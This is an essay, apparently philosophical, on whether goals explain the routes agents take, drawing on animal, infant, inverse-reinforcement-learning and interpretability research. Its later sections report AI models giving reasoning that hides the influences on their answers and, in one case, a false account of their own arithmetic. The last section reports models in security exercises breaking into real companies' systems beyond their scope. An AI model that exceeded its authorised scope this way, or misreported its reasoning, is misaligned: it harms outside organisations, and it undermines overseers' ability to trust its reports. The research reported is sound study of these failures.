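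Long training does not always produce habits. Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010 that rats with two responses available, each for a different food, remained sensitive to devaluation even after extended training. The results for people are less settled. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had trained for three days kept responding for a snack after just eating their fill of it, while people who had trained for one day cut back. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five experiments in which longer training failed to produce habits.

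How much an animal's movements vary is poor evidence of whether it is acting from habit or pursuing a goal. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle wrote in 1949 that each performance of a mere habit is a replica of the ones before. Huffermann objects that no action is an exact replica of an earlier one, and cites Bernstein's smiths as evidence. An overtrained rat also varies the path of its paw from press to press.

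### Testing one feature at a time

The reasoning behind devaluation applies to the features of a route as well as to whole actions. To find out whether a goal explains a feature, we can change the goal, keep the circumstances the same, and see whether the feature changes. The grip on Rosenbaum's bar changed with the goal, and so did the way Cavallo's participants reached for the bottle. The strong thesis is therefore false if it means that no feature of a movement depends on the agent's goal.

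The reply that such features are themselves small goals is plausible for the grip, which people can notice and choose, but much less so for the exact height of the wrist halfway through a reach, since the participants probably didn't know it differed. A defender of the strong thesis can use this same fact. If a reason explains only what the agent could be aware of intending, then the goal may have caused the difference in height without being the agent's reason for it. On that view, the bottle experiment shows how far a goal influences movement, and the bar experiment is better evidence about reasons.

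Defenders of the weak thesis can use motor redundancy to help identify which features of an action a goal leaves open. In the pressing task, the goal explains the total force but not how the fingers share it. If someone is trying to press equally with both fingers, their goal does explain how the force is shared. But the tilted stick shows that we can't tell which features a goal explains just by watching which deviations people correct, so we also have to vary the goal.

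Different features of the same action can also have different explanations. In 1949 Tolman and Henry Gleitman trained rats to find equal amounts of food at either end of a T-shaped maze, where one end was dark and the other lit. The rats then received shocks in a separate dark room. Back in the maze, they chose the lit end. Their wish to avoid another shock explains that turn, but hunger doesn't, because there was as much food at the dark end. If one of these rats had also pushed off with its right hind leg, as it had on every earlier run, habit might explain why it used that leg, while hunger explained why it ran and fear explained why it turned toward the light.

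The same goes for Clyde. Suppose he has gone to the kitchen at nine every evening for years. Tonight he knows the beer is finished, but at nine he walks down the hall to the kitchen anyway. If he went out of habit, "he wanted a beer" is a false explanation of tonight's walk, even though it fits the direction he took. On another night he may be going for a beer and still take the hall out of habit. To find out, we could put a second refrigerator beyond the dining room, tell him the beer is in there, and see whether he still sets off down the hall.

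## Inferring a route from a goal, and a goal from a route

If Clyde hears that the beer is in a second refrigerator beyond the dining room, most of us would expect him to go through the dining room. To justify that expectation, we need to know both his goal and how his rooms connect, and to assume that he won't walk further than he needs to. We can also reason in the other direction. If we see him head into the dining room, we can guess that he wants something at the far end. Computer scientists and psychologists have worked out mathematical versions of both inferences.

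They describe the agent's situation in four terms. A state is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next, such as where Clyde is standing and which doors are open. An action is something the agent can do in a state. A reward is a number that measures how good a certain action is for the agent in a certain state, and a cost is a negative reward. A policy says which action the agent takes in each state, or with what probability. A policy covers more than a route because it includes what the agent would do in states it never reaches.

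A reward can express a goal. For example, Clyde might receive a reward of −1 for each step until he has the beer, and 0 for each step after that.

### How much of a route a goal fixes

Suppose an agent starts on a large grid and makes four moves, each one square right or one square up. It has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible routes. If its goal is the square two to the right and two up, it has to make two moves in each direction, which it can do in 6 orders.

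We can measure the uncertainty about its route in bits. With 16 equally likely routes, the uncertainty is 4 bits, because four yes-or-no questions, each halving the possibilities, would identify the route. Knowing the goal leaves 6 equally likely routes, which reduces the uncertainty by about a third, to log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

Other goals determine more of the route. For example, only one route leads to the square four to the right. If all 16 routes are equally likely, it takes 4 bits of information to identify the one the agent took, and knowing where the agent ends up leaves about 2 of those bits unknown on average.

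Every route to the goal on this grid is a shortest route, because the agent can't move left or down. If it could, with no limit on the number of moves, it would have infinitely many routes to its goal, including 96 that first reach it on the sixth move. If we then assume that it takes a shortest route, only the original 6 remain.

Obstacles can remove the rest of the uncertainty. Four of the 6 routes pass through the central square, which is one square right of the start and one up. If that square is blocked, the agent must go either right twice and then up twice, or up twice and then right twice. If the square directly above the start is also blocked, only the route that starts by going right remains.

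| What we know | Routes left | Uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Four moves, each right or up | 16 | 4 |
| The goal as well | 6 | 2.6 |
| The central square is blocked as well | 2 | 1 |
| The square above the start is blocked as well | 1 | 0 |

A goal, an assumption of efficiency and the constraints can therefore determine a route that the goal alone does not. They explain different choices along the route. The blocked square explains why the agent first went right rather than up, and the goal explains why it turned upward after two moves rather than continuing right.

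On the open grid, the goal explains how many moves the agent makes in each direction but not their order, so the agent has to pick an order without a reason to prefer it, like a shopper choosing among identical cans. When both squares are blocked, an agent that knows about them and wants to save effort has reasons that fully explain its route, including the order of its moves. If it takes short routes only because someone built it that way, its efficiency helps cause the route but isn't one of the agent's reasons for taking it.

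### Working back from the route

An observer can infer a goal from a route by asking which goal would have made that route likely. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposes that people do something like this when they watch each other.

Their model needs a rule for how likely an agent is to take each route, and the rule has to allow for detours and mistakes. A common one is:

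*P(route | goal) is proportional to exp(−b × cost of the route)*

The number *b* measures how reliably the agent avoids unnecessary cost. If *b* is 0, the agent is equally likely to take any route. If *b* is very large, the agent almost always takes a route with the lowest cost. Ziebart and colleagues applied this kind of rule to whole routes in 2008, as Armstrong and Mindermann note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Baker and colleagues applied it to one move at a time, so a move is more likely when the expected cost of reaching the goal after it is lower.

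Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the goal:

*P(goal | route) is proportional to P(route | goal) × P(goal)*

P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed before the agent moved. Suppose a wall with a gap in it stands between an agent and two places, A and B, which seem equally likely goals. The agent can go through the gap or round the end of the wall, at these costs:

| Goal | Cost through the gap | Cost round the wall | Probability of going round, if *b* = 1 |
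|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 11 | 0.73 |
| B | 10 | 13 | 0.05 |

If the agent goes round the wall, the probability that it is heading for A is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.05), or about 94%. If the wall had no gap, the agent would have to go round it whatever its goal, and the probability would stay at 50%. What we can infer about a goal from a route therefore depends on which other routes were open.

Baker and colleagues found that people's judgements depend on this too. They showed 16 people animations of a dot, described as an intelligent alien, moving around a wall towards places marked A, B and C. Each animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. When the alien had gone round a wall with a gap in it, participants thought B much less likely than when the wall was solid.

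In a second experiment, people saw most of a route and judged what the alien had been aiming for earlier. In a third, they saw an alien take one or more routes and predicted how it would travel from a new starting point. The researchers compared the answers with three versions of the model and with a rule of thumb that the alien wants whatever it last moved towards. In the table, 1 is a perfect correlation with people's answers.

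| Assumption about the goal | Goal at the moment | Goal at an earlier moment | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever the alien last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did almost as well as the model, so the 0.97 is only limited evidence for the model. Better evidence comes from a few trials in which the alien's latest move pointed equally towards A and B. People then used the earlier part of the route, and rated A nearly twice as likely as B if the alien had gone round the wall rather than through the gap. The rule of thumb can't explain that difference. But no single version of the model did best in all three experiments, so people seem to expect different kinds of goal in different tasks.

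These results concern how observers explain routes and don't show that real agents choose routes by the formula. The participants had also been told in advance that the dots were intelligent.

The third experiment does bear on the strong thesis, whose defenders can treat any feature of a route as a small goal. Baker and colleagues point out that one can always explain a path by inventing enough stops along it. In their model, each extra stop makes the explanation less probable to begin with, so adding one is justified only if it explains something that would otherwise be a coincidence. If someone makes one small detour on the way home, she may have just wandered. But if she goes well out of her way to pass the same corner, whether she sets out from the office or the doctor's, she probably has business there. A defender of the strong thesis needs evidence of this kind before counting Clyde's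 passage down the hall as a goal of its own.

### What infants expect

Babies seem to expect efficient routes before they can talk. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) reported the original experiment, which tested one-year-olds, and later work found the same at nine months. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) describes the method. Infants repeatedly watched a small circle reach a large one by jumping over a rectangle. The experimenters then removed the rectangle, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump.

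Infants usually look longer at something they don't expect. The straight path was new to them and the jump was familiar, so if they had only been watching for a change, they should have looked longer at the straight path.

Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, considered two simpler explanations. Infants might know only that things travel straight when nothing is in the way, or they might have learned during the experiment that this circle was efficient. Liu and Spelke therefore kept an obstacle in the way throughout. Twenty infants, all six months old, first watched a ball jump over tall barriers, always just high enough to clear them. Then the ball cleared a very low barrier with either a low jump or a needlessly high one. Neither path was straight, and the high jump was more familiar, but the infants looked at the high jump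 for 16.2 seconds on average and the low jump for 11.4. In another experiment, infants expected efficient jumps even from a ball that had earlier jumped for no reason.

Others have found similar results with different animations. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested 47 eleven-month-olds over Zoom. The infants looked longer when an agent that had been going around obstacles kept taking the detour after the path was clear. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025) found that one-year-olds looked at an unnecessary detour for 17.3 seconds and at a direct path for 10.0. But the study found no sign that one-year-olds expect a helper to choose the action that saves somebody else the most effort. They may expect efficiency only in an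 agent's route to its own goal.

Csibra and Gergely think infants follow a "principle of rational action", under which a goal explains an action only if the action seems the most justifiable way to reach the goal in the circumstances. If people first understand goals this way, the strong thesis does not describe that understanding. An infant who sees the circle jump over nothing still sees it reach the large circle, but the goal no longer explains how the circle got there.

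The principle is too strict for adults. A man who takes the long way round because he doesn't know about the gap in the wall is still going to the shop to buy milk. Csibra and Gergely think such cases are why children come to explain actions by beliefs and desires. An infant need only relate the action to the goal and the actual obstacles. Once an agent can be wrong about the obstacles, the child has to consider what the agent thinks is there, and so moves from a bare goal to a full reason, in the terms used for Clyde.

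### Many rewards, one policy

Baker's participants had three marked places to choose from. Without such a list, far more goals would fit any route. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the general problem of inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour, known as inverse reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one of their motives was that a reward often describes behaviour much more briefly than a policy does. For example, "He wants a beer" is shorter than a policy listing what Clyde would do in every room.

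An agent's behavior doesn't determine a unique goal. A reward of zero for every action makes all policies equally good, so it fits whatever the agent does. Doubling all of an agent's rewards, or adding the same number to each, need not change its best policy, so the same behavior can fit different rewards. These cases are easy to set aside, but other ambiguities are harder to resolve.

In 1999 Ng and colleagues described a way to change rewards substantially without changing the best policy, called potential-based reward shaping. Give each state *s* any number you like, its potential Φ(*s*). Then replace each reward *r* with:

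*r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)*

Here *a* is the action, *s′* is the state it leads to, and γ is a number up to 1 that measures how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. The agent gains the potential of each state it enters and loses the potential of each state it leaves. These gains and losses cancel along a route, except at its two ends.

Suppose the agent is in the open grid again, with a reward of −1 per move and γ equal to 1. The square to the right of the start has a potential of 10, and every other square has a potential of 0. An agent that goes right, right, up and up receives 9, −11, −1 and −1, for a total of −4. One that goes up, up, right and right receives −1 four times, which is also −4. As long as potentials count as zero once the agent has finished, adding them leaves every route's total unchanged. So an observer can't tell an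 agent that is indifferent to the square on the right from one that likes arriving there and dislikes leaving by the same amount.

Recent papers specify exactly how much ambiguity remains, mostly assuming that the agent follows a rule like the one with *b*, which makes better actions more likely but not certain. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that behaviour in one known environment identifies such an agent's rewards only up to a potential. No amount of data can resolve this ambiguity, because rewards that differ only by a potential produce the same behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general spaces of states and actions, and adds that behaviour also does not determine the rewards for anything the agent never does.

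*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a formula that works back from an observed policy to a reward function. For any choice of how valuable each state is to the agent at each time, exactly one reward function produces those values and makes the observed policy the best one. Many reward functions therefore fit the same policy, so the paper narrows the choice by adding assumptions, for instance that most rewards are zero.

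Another way to narrow down the possible rewards is to observe the agent in a different environment. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, we can identify the rewards by observing behavior in two sufficiently different environments, or by observing agents that share the same rewards but look different distances ahead. Suppose the 9 in the grid is a reward for moving right from the start, wherever that leads. If we change the grid so that moving right and moving up from the start lead to the same square, an agent that only minds having to move will have no preference between them, but an agent with the 9 will move right.

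The problem gets harder when the agent is still learning or its behaviour depends on other agents. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied an observer who watches someone still learning to act well, as people often are. They proved guarantees for some methods of inferring preferences in this setting, and showed that in other cases no guarantee is possible. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that watching players follow one fixed pair of policies may not be enough to recover a player's exact rewards. The aim is therefore to find rewards that would lead the player to respond to others in nearly the same way.

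This weaker aim is often good enough for predicting a route, since all the rewards that fit a policy predict the same routes. But each implies a different account of what the agent wants. In the grid, "it likes arriving at that square" explains as much of the route as "it doesn't care", and may still be false. So we can't tell whether a goal explanation is true from how much of the behaviour it would explain.

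### Goals, mistakes and beliefs

So far the observer has known how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption, because people make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. Their "planner" is whatever turns a reward into a policy, including all the agent's biases and limitations. The observer sees only the policy and has to work out both the planner and the reward.

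This can't be done from behaviour alone. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. Here are four ways to account for everything Clyde does:

| Planner | Reward | What this implies about Clyde |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly sensible | Having a beer | He wants a beer and goes about getting it reasonably well |
| Ignores rewards | None | He wants nothing, and would do the same whatever he wanted |
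| Takes the best next action | 1 for each thing he in fact does | He wants to make each of these movements for its own sake |
| Takes the worst next action | −1 for each thing he in fact does | He dislikes each of these movements and always does what he dislikes most |

The third row shows the strong thesis as it stands if its defender counts every feature of a route as a small goal. This version fits Clyde's route perfectly, but it would fit equally well if he had walked in circles.

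Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account favours the wrong rows. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any account that yields Clyde's policy must contain at least as much information as the policy does. The last three rows contain little more than that, while the first must also specify which of his habits are mistakes. The argument is only partly formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and they have to assume a reasonable one.

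One could object that the observer has Clyde's whole policy from the start. Someone who has seen him only a few times can use "he wants a beer" to predict what he will do if the hall is blocked, whereas a list of past movements predicts nothing. This objection is fair against the last three rows, but the same paper describes a fifth account, in which Clyde wants to avoid beer and his planner reliably gets him the opposite of what he wants. That account is about as simple as the first and makes all the same predictions.

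Nobody takes the fifth account seriously, and Armstrong and Mindermann think this is because people share assumptions about what others want and which mistakes they make. They call these assumptions normative and argue that observation alone can't supply them. Experimenters rely on a similar assumption. When a rat that has been ill presses the lever less, we conclude that it had been pressing for food. This conclusion assumes that illness makes food less attractive, which is very safe to assume but can't be established from the pressing alone.

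Beliefs raise the same difficulty even if the goal is known. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that wants patients to recover and has learned exactly how often each of two treatments works, say a tablet that helps 40% of patients and an injection that helps 60%. Some new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. The AI may believe that the injection would help 80% of these patients and the tablet 20%, or that the tablet would help 80% and the injection 40%. Both beliefs fit all the results from earlier patients, so an observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

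Observers can sometimes rule out a choice, and this is easier if many earlier patients already had the blood pressure in question. They can learn more by changing the circumstances. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an agent that chooses between two treatments, one that works only when a hidden condition is present and one that works only when it is absent. The experimenter varies the chance of that condition and notes where the agent switches treatments. If the agent is indifferent when the chance is 25%, it must think the first treatment is three times as effective as the second, since 25% of the first's effectiveness equals 75% of the second's. This inference assumes the agent's goal and competence, just as inferring a goal assumes its beliefs and competence.

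### Intending an outcome

Even if we know an agent's rewards and beliefs, we may want to know which of the many results of its behaviour it was acting to bring about. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition under which an agent intends to cause an outcome by its action if another action would become just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to cause the outcome too.

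For instance, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because leaving the garage alone would suit him just as well if he were sure to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire even if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway. When several outcomes together make up an agent's reason, the intended outcomes are the smallest set that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative as good.

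Some steps toward a goal also count as intended. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans and work the espresso machine. If the beans were sure to arrive anyway, the robot could skip getting them and do equally well, so under the definition it intends to get them. The definition, like the weak thesis, therefore allows a goal to explain the necessary parts of a route.

The definition is less clear about the details of a step. Suppose there are beans on two equally near shelves, and the robot takes some from the left one. If we describe the outcome as having beans, then under the definition the robot intends to have beans. If we describe it as having beans from the left shelf, guaranteeing that outcome would also let the robot skip the step, so the robot seems to intend to have beans from that shelf, even though beans from the other would have done. The definition applies to whichever outcomes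 the model contains and doesn't specify how finely to describe them.

Another example from Ward and colleagues shows what the definition does not settle when two routes are equally good. A program recommends videos and scores 1 if the user watches and 0 if not. Half of users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and the program has access to each user's preference. A user watches any video that matches her preference or is addictive.

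| Policy | Average score | Average score if watching were guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Show addictive videos | 1 | 1 |
| Show what the user prefers | 1 | 1 |
| Always show comedy | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose the program shows the user addictive videos. Always showing comedy would be worse for the program's goal, but would be just as good if she were sure to watch. So the program intends her to watch, which explains why it doesn't always show comedy. This intention doesn't explain why the program chooses addictive videos over the ones she prefers, because those would be just as good for its goal even if she weren't sure to watch. That choice may be the most important thing about the program's behaviour to the user, and something else has to explain it, such as how the program was trained.

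The definition refers to what the agent believes and values, which observers often can't see. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version that relies on behaviour alone, and they have tried it on trained networks. Observers fix an outcome in advance and check whether the agent changes its policy. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent always chooses a best policy, whatever the observers change, and switches policies only when it gains by doing so. A program that picks at random between two policies tied for best breaks the second condition. It might switch by chance after the observers fix an outcome it doesn't care about, and they would wrongly conclude that it intended that outcome.

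## Artificial agents: assigned goals, stated reasons and actual steps

Someone who can only watch an agent has to guess what it believes and values, and many different rewards will fit whatever it does. With a trained neural network, researchers can also read its internal states, change them and see what happens. This lets them separate four things that are hard to tell apart in a person:

| | Where researchers look for it |
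|---|---|
| Assigned goal | The instructions a system receives, or the reward its designers use in training |
| Learned goal | What the system aims at after training, judging by its internal states or its choices in new circumstances |
| Stated reason | What the system writes about why or how it acts |
| Steps | Its moves, and the computations that produce them |

### Plans inside a game-playing network

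Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards alone. Nobody had programmed it to plan or given it a model of what its moves would do.

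The researchers looked for plans with probes, which are simple classifiers that each predict one piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square, the probes predicted which direction the player would next step onto it from, and which way the player would next push a box off it. These predictions usually formed connected paths from the boxes to the targets. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before its first move, the paths came to match its later moves more closely.

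A pattern in a network's activity that predicts its moves might not help produce them. Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result, where the network normally took the short one. They altered its internal activity so that it represented the player as never entering the short route and as starting down the long one. The network then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they altered. When the routes were for a box instead of the player, it did so in 56% to 81% of attempts. Random alterations of similar size worked in at most about a third of attempts.

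The altered plan explains why the network took the long route, whereas the goal and the level don't, because they were the same with and without the alteration. But the goal still affects what the network plans. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), researchers imposed a worse plan on a network of this type and then stopped interfering. In most cases, the network formed a better plan and followed it.

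These results also help answer Hilbert's objection that Dretske's account has trouble with long sequences of actions. The Sokoban network learned from rewards, as Dretske's rat did, yet it acquired states that represent moves it has not made. The results do not establish whether each of those states gained its influence because of what it indicated, as Dretske's account requires.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a way to read the network's plan without probes. The network keeps many grids of numbers, each with one number per square of the board. A high number in a "down" grid means a box on that square will go down. When the researchers changed the numbers in the grids for boxes and for the player, the network made a different next move 88% of the time.

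They could then watch the network choose between two equally good routes. In one level, a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. At first both routes were active. But each direction suppresses the others on the same square, and the connections for "down" and "right" differ in strength, which broke the tie. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. The goal gives no reason to pick one route over the other, just as wanting soup gives the shopper no reason to pick one can over the other, but in the network we can see what made the difference.

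The same study found that the network learned a different goal from the one it was assigned. In training, the network lost 0.1 of a point for every step, and it does tend to take short routes. But the numbers that make up its plan do not reflect the length of a route, although an observer who knew about the penalty would naturally say that it takes short routes to save moves. The network extends every candidate route a few squares at a time, so a short one usually connects the box to the target first and suppresses the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the network take the longer of two routes.

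The penalty may well explain why training produced a network that works like this, which would make it a structuring cause in Dretske's sense. That doesn't mean the network now compares routes by length. Taufeeque and colleagues think the part of the network that estimates future reward probably counts the squares in the plan, so the network may represent a route's length without using it to choose between routes.

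### Goals and beliefs in language models

A language model can receive its goal in words. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told GPT-OSS-20B, a publicly downloadable OpenAI model, to reach a goal square on a grid one move at a time. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time.

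The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves took it towards the key. In another set of grids, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs, though its assigned goal favoured neither route. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal square did not fully suppress this association.

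They also used a probe to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The map was roughly right about the goal and the model's own position, but much less accurate about the walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed one. The model may have made those moves because it represented the grid wrongly, like the man who takes the long way round because he doesn't know about the gap in the wall.

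The figure probably overstates how many mistakes false beliefs explain. There are only four moves, so some mistakes will look correct on an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed map did. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity in a single layer, its moves did not change, so they have not shown that the map guides the moves. Bush and colleagues did show that plans guide moves in Sokoban.

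Poetry provides better causal evidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from their employer Anthropic, completed a rhyming couplet. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They examined the model's internal features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable ideas. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line.

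When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the middle of the line to lead up to it. They also inserted features for a new final word in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. One line about a peaceful night became "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The planned ending therefore explains some of the words before it, which supports the weak thesis. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan its endings.

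### Inferring intentions from outside

Most people who deal with an AI system can't look inside it. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, developed a method that needs only a record of what an agent did and in what situations. It works in three stages:

1. The user chooses simple descriptions of situations, for example whether the agent is holding an ingredient.
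2. The method estimates how often the agent takes each action in each kind of situation, and which situation tends to follow. The result is a graph whose points are situations and whose arrows are actions with probabilities.
3. The user proposes desires that the agent might have, such as delivering soup, and the method calculates how strongly the agent seems to intend each one at any moment.

The user can then use the graph to answer three questions: what the agent wants to do now, how it plans to do it, and why it would take a certain action in a certain situation. The second and third questions are about the route. But the answers can't be more detailed than the user's descriptions. If these mention what the agent is holding but not where it is standing, the graph can't explain the path it walks across the kitchen.

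How much of the behaviour the method covers also depends on the user. Some behaviour will fit none of the desires she has proposed, and she can examine it for desires she has overlooked. She can also change how committed the agent has to be, and requiring less commitment makes more of the behaviour intelligible but the explanations less reliable. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that the agent has the proposed goals, since the user can increase it by proposing more desires or requiring less commitment. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure reliability separately, which gives some protection against this.

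### What models write about their reasons

An observer can also ask the system how it reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95 by combining the results of two parallel internal processes. One estimated that the sum was near 92, while the other determined from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

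The model didn't add 36 and 59 that way, though it is a good method. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition from people's explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. Unlike the man at Anscombe's pump, who has no answer to give about his muscles, the model gave a fluent answer about steps it had not taken. The researchers say their method gives them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures a small part of what the model does.

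Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have measured how often that reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. They often plant a hint in a multiple-choice question and, if the model switches to the hinted answer, check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Richard Young tested 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. He compared the results with those Chen and colleagues published in 2025 for two models.

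| Model | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Chen and colleagues) | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Chen and colleagues) | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of Young's 12 | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of Young's 12 | 89.9% |

The percentages depend partly on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The percentages also depend on whether one reads only the model's final answer or also the reasoning before it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young looked at 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. The final answer did not mention the hint in more than half of them, and neither the answer nor the reasoning mentioned it in 11.8%.

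A model can mention a clue without saying that it acted on it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, therefore counted only reasoning that stated a decision to tailor the answer. They gave 15 models clues to a user's preferences, such as the user's politics. Some clues were in the user's message, and others came from a tool, as when a model looks through someone's email. All 15 models stated the decision less often when an identically worded clue came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

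These studies show whether a model's reasoning mentions an influence, but not whether the reasoning produces the answer. Sometimes the decision seems to come before the reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a probe could predict whether a model would use an external tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When they pushed the model's internal activity towards the opposite decision, its behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning it then wrote often justified the new decision.

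*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports the opposite result for a model that writes its reasoning and then decides where to go. When researchers kept the model's description of the scene but randomly reversed the directions in it, its navigation score fell to 16.8%, and its ability to produce a path to a target declined similarly. So a conclusion in words can control a path. The interface problem in philosophy is to explain this kind of connection for human intentions. However, the more capable versions of this model navigated better when they wrote no reasoning.

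A stated reason therefore has to be tested case by case to see whether it explains what a system does. One test is whether the explanation predicts what happens when the circumstances change. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied this test to an error by Google's Gemma-3-27B in *Would this change your answer?*. In 26 of 30 attempts, the model misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce. The code called two quantities "max" and "min", although the first was not the maximum. When the researchers changed the names to "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 attempts, so the names had caused most of the errors.

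Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity help predict the results of such experiments. Another AI system made the predictions, and it did no better with any of the three tools than by reading the conversation alone. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour but almost never indicated that one had led to the other.

### Models that entered real systems

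In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. Each model was doing a security exercise in which it had to find secret information on a fictional company's machine. It was told that it had no internet access, but because of a configuration error it did.

Anthropic found that the models pursued only the exercise. Their goal of finding the secret therefore explains why they kept looking for ways into machines. But someone who knew only the task would not have expected them to enter real companies' systems, since the target was fictional and the exercise was supposed to be sealed off. To explain why they did, we need to know how they interpreted their surroundings.

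Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target's. This belief explains why it attacked that company rather than another. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

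An internal research model lost contact with its target machine, which had shut down on schedule. The model tested whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into neighbouring systems that it took to be other competitors' targets. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. Anthropic reran the episode from that point, and the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. It always stopped when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the environment was simulated. The model's beliefs about its surroundings clearly affected what it did.

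Claude Mythos 5 is a harder case. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic attributed its behaviour to that belief. In September the company said it should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's stated beliefs. When other copies of the model were shown the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

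Anthropic also reran the model from just before it committed to a harmful plan. Stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. The model abandoned the plan every time only when it was told outright that the machine was live on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the explanation that the model attacked because it thought nothing was real may be false, even though it would account for the behaviour well.

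Some of the behaviour seems to depend on neither the task nor the model's beliefs about its surroundings. Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three turns of its own activity came between the same reminder and its next action. Anthropic suspects that the model tended to carry on with whatever it was already doing.
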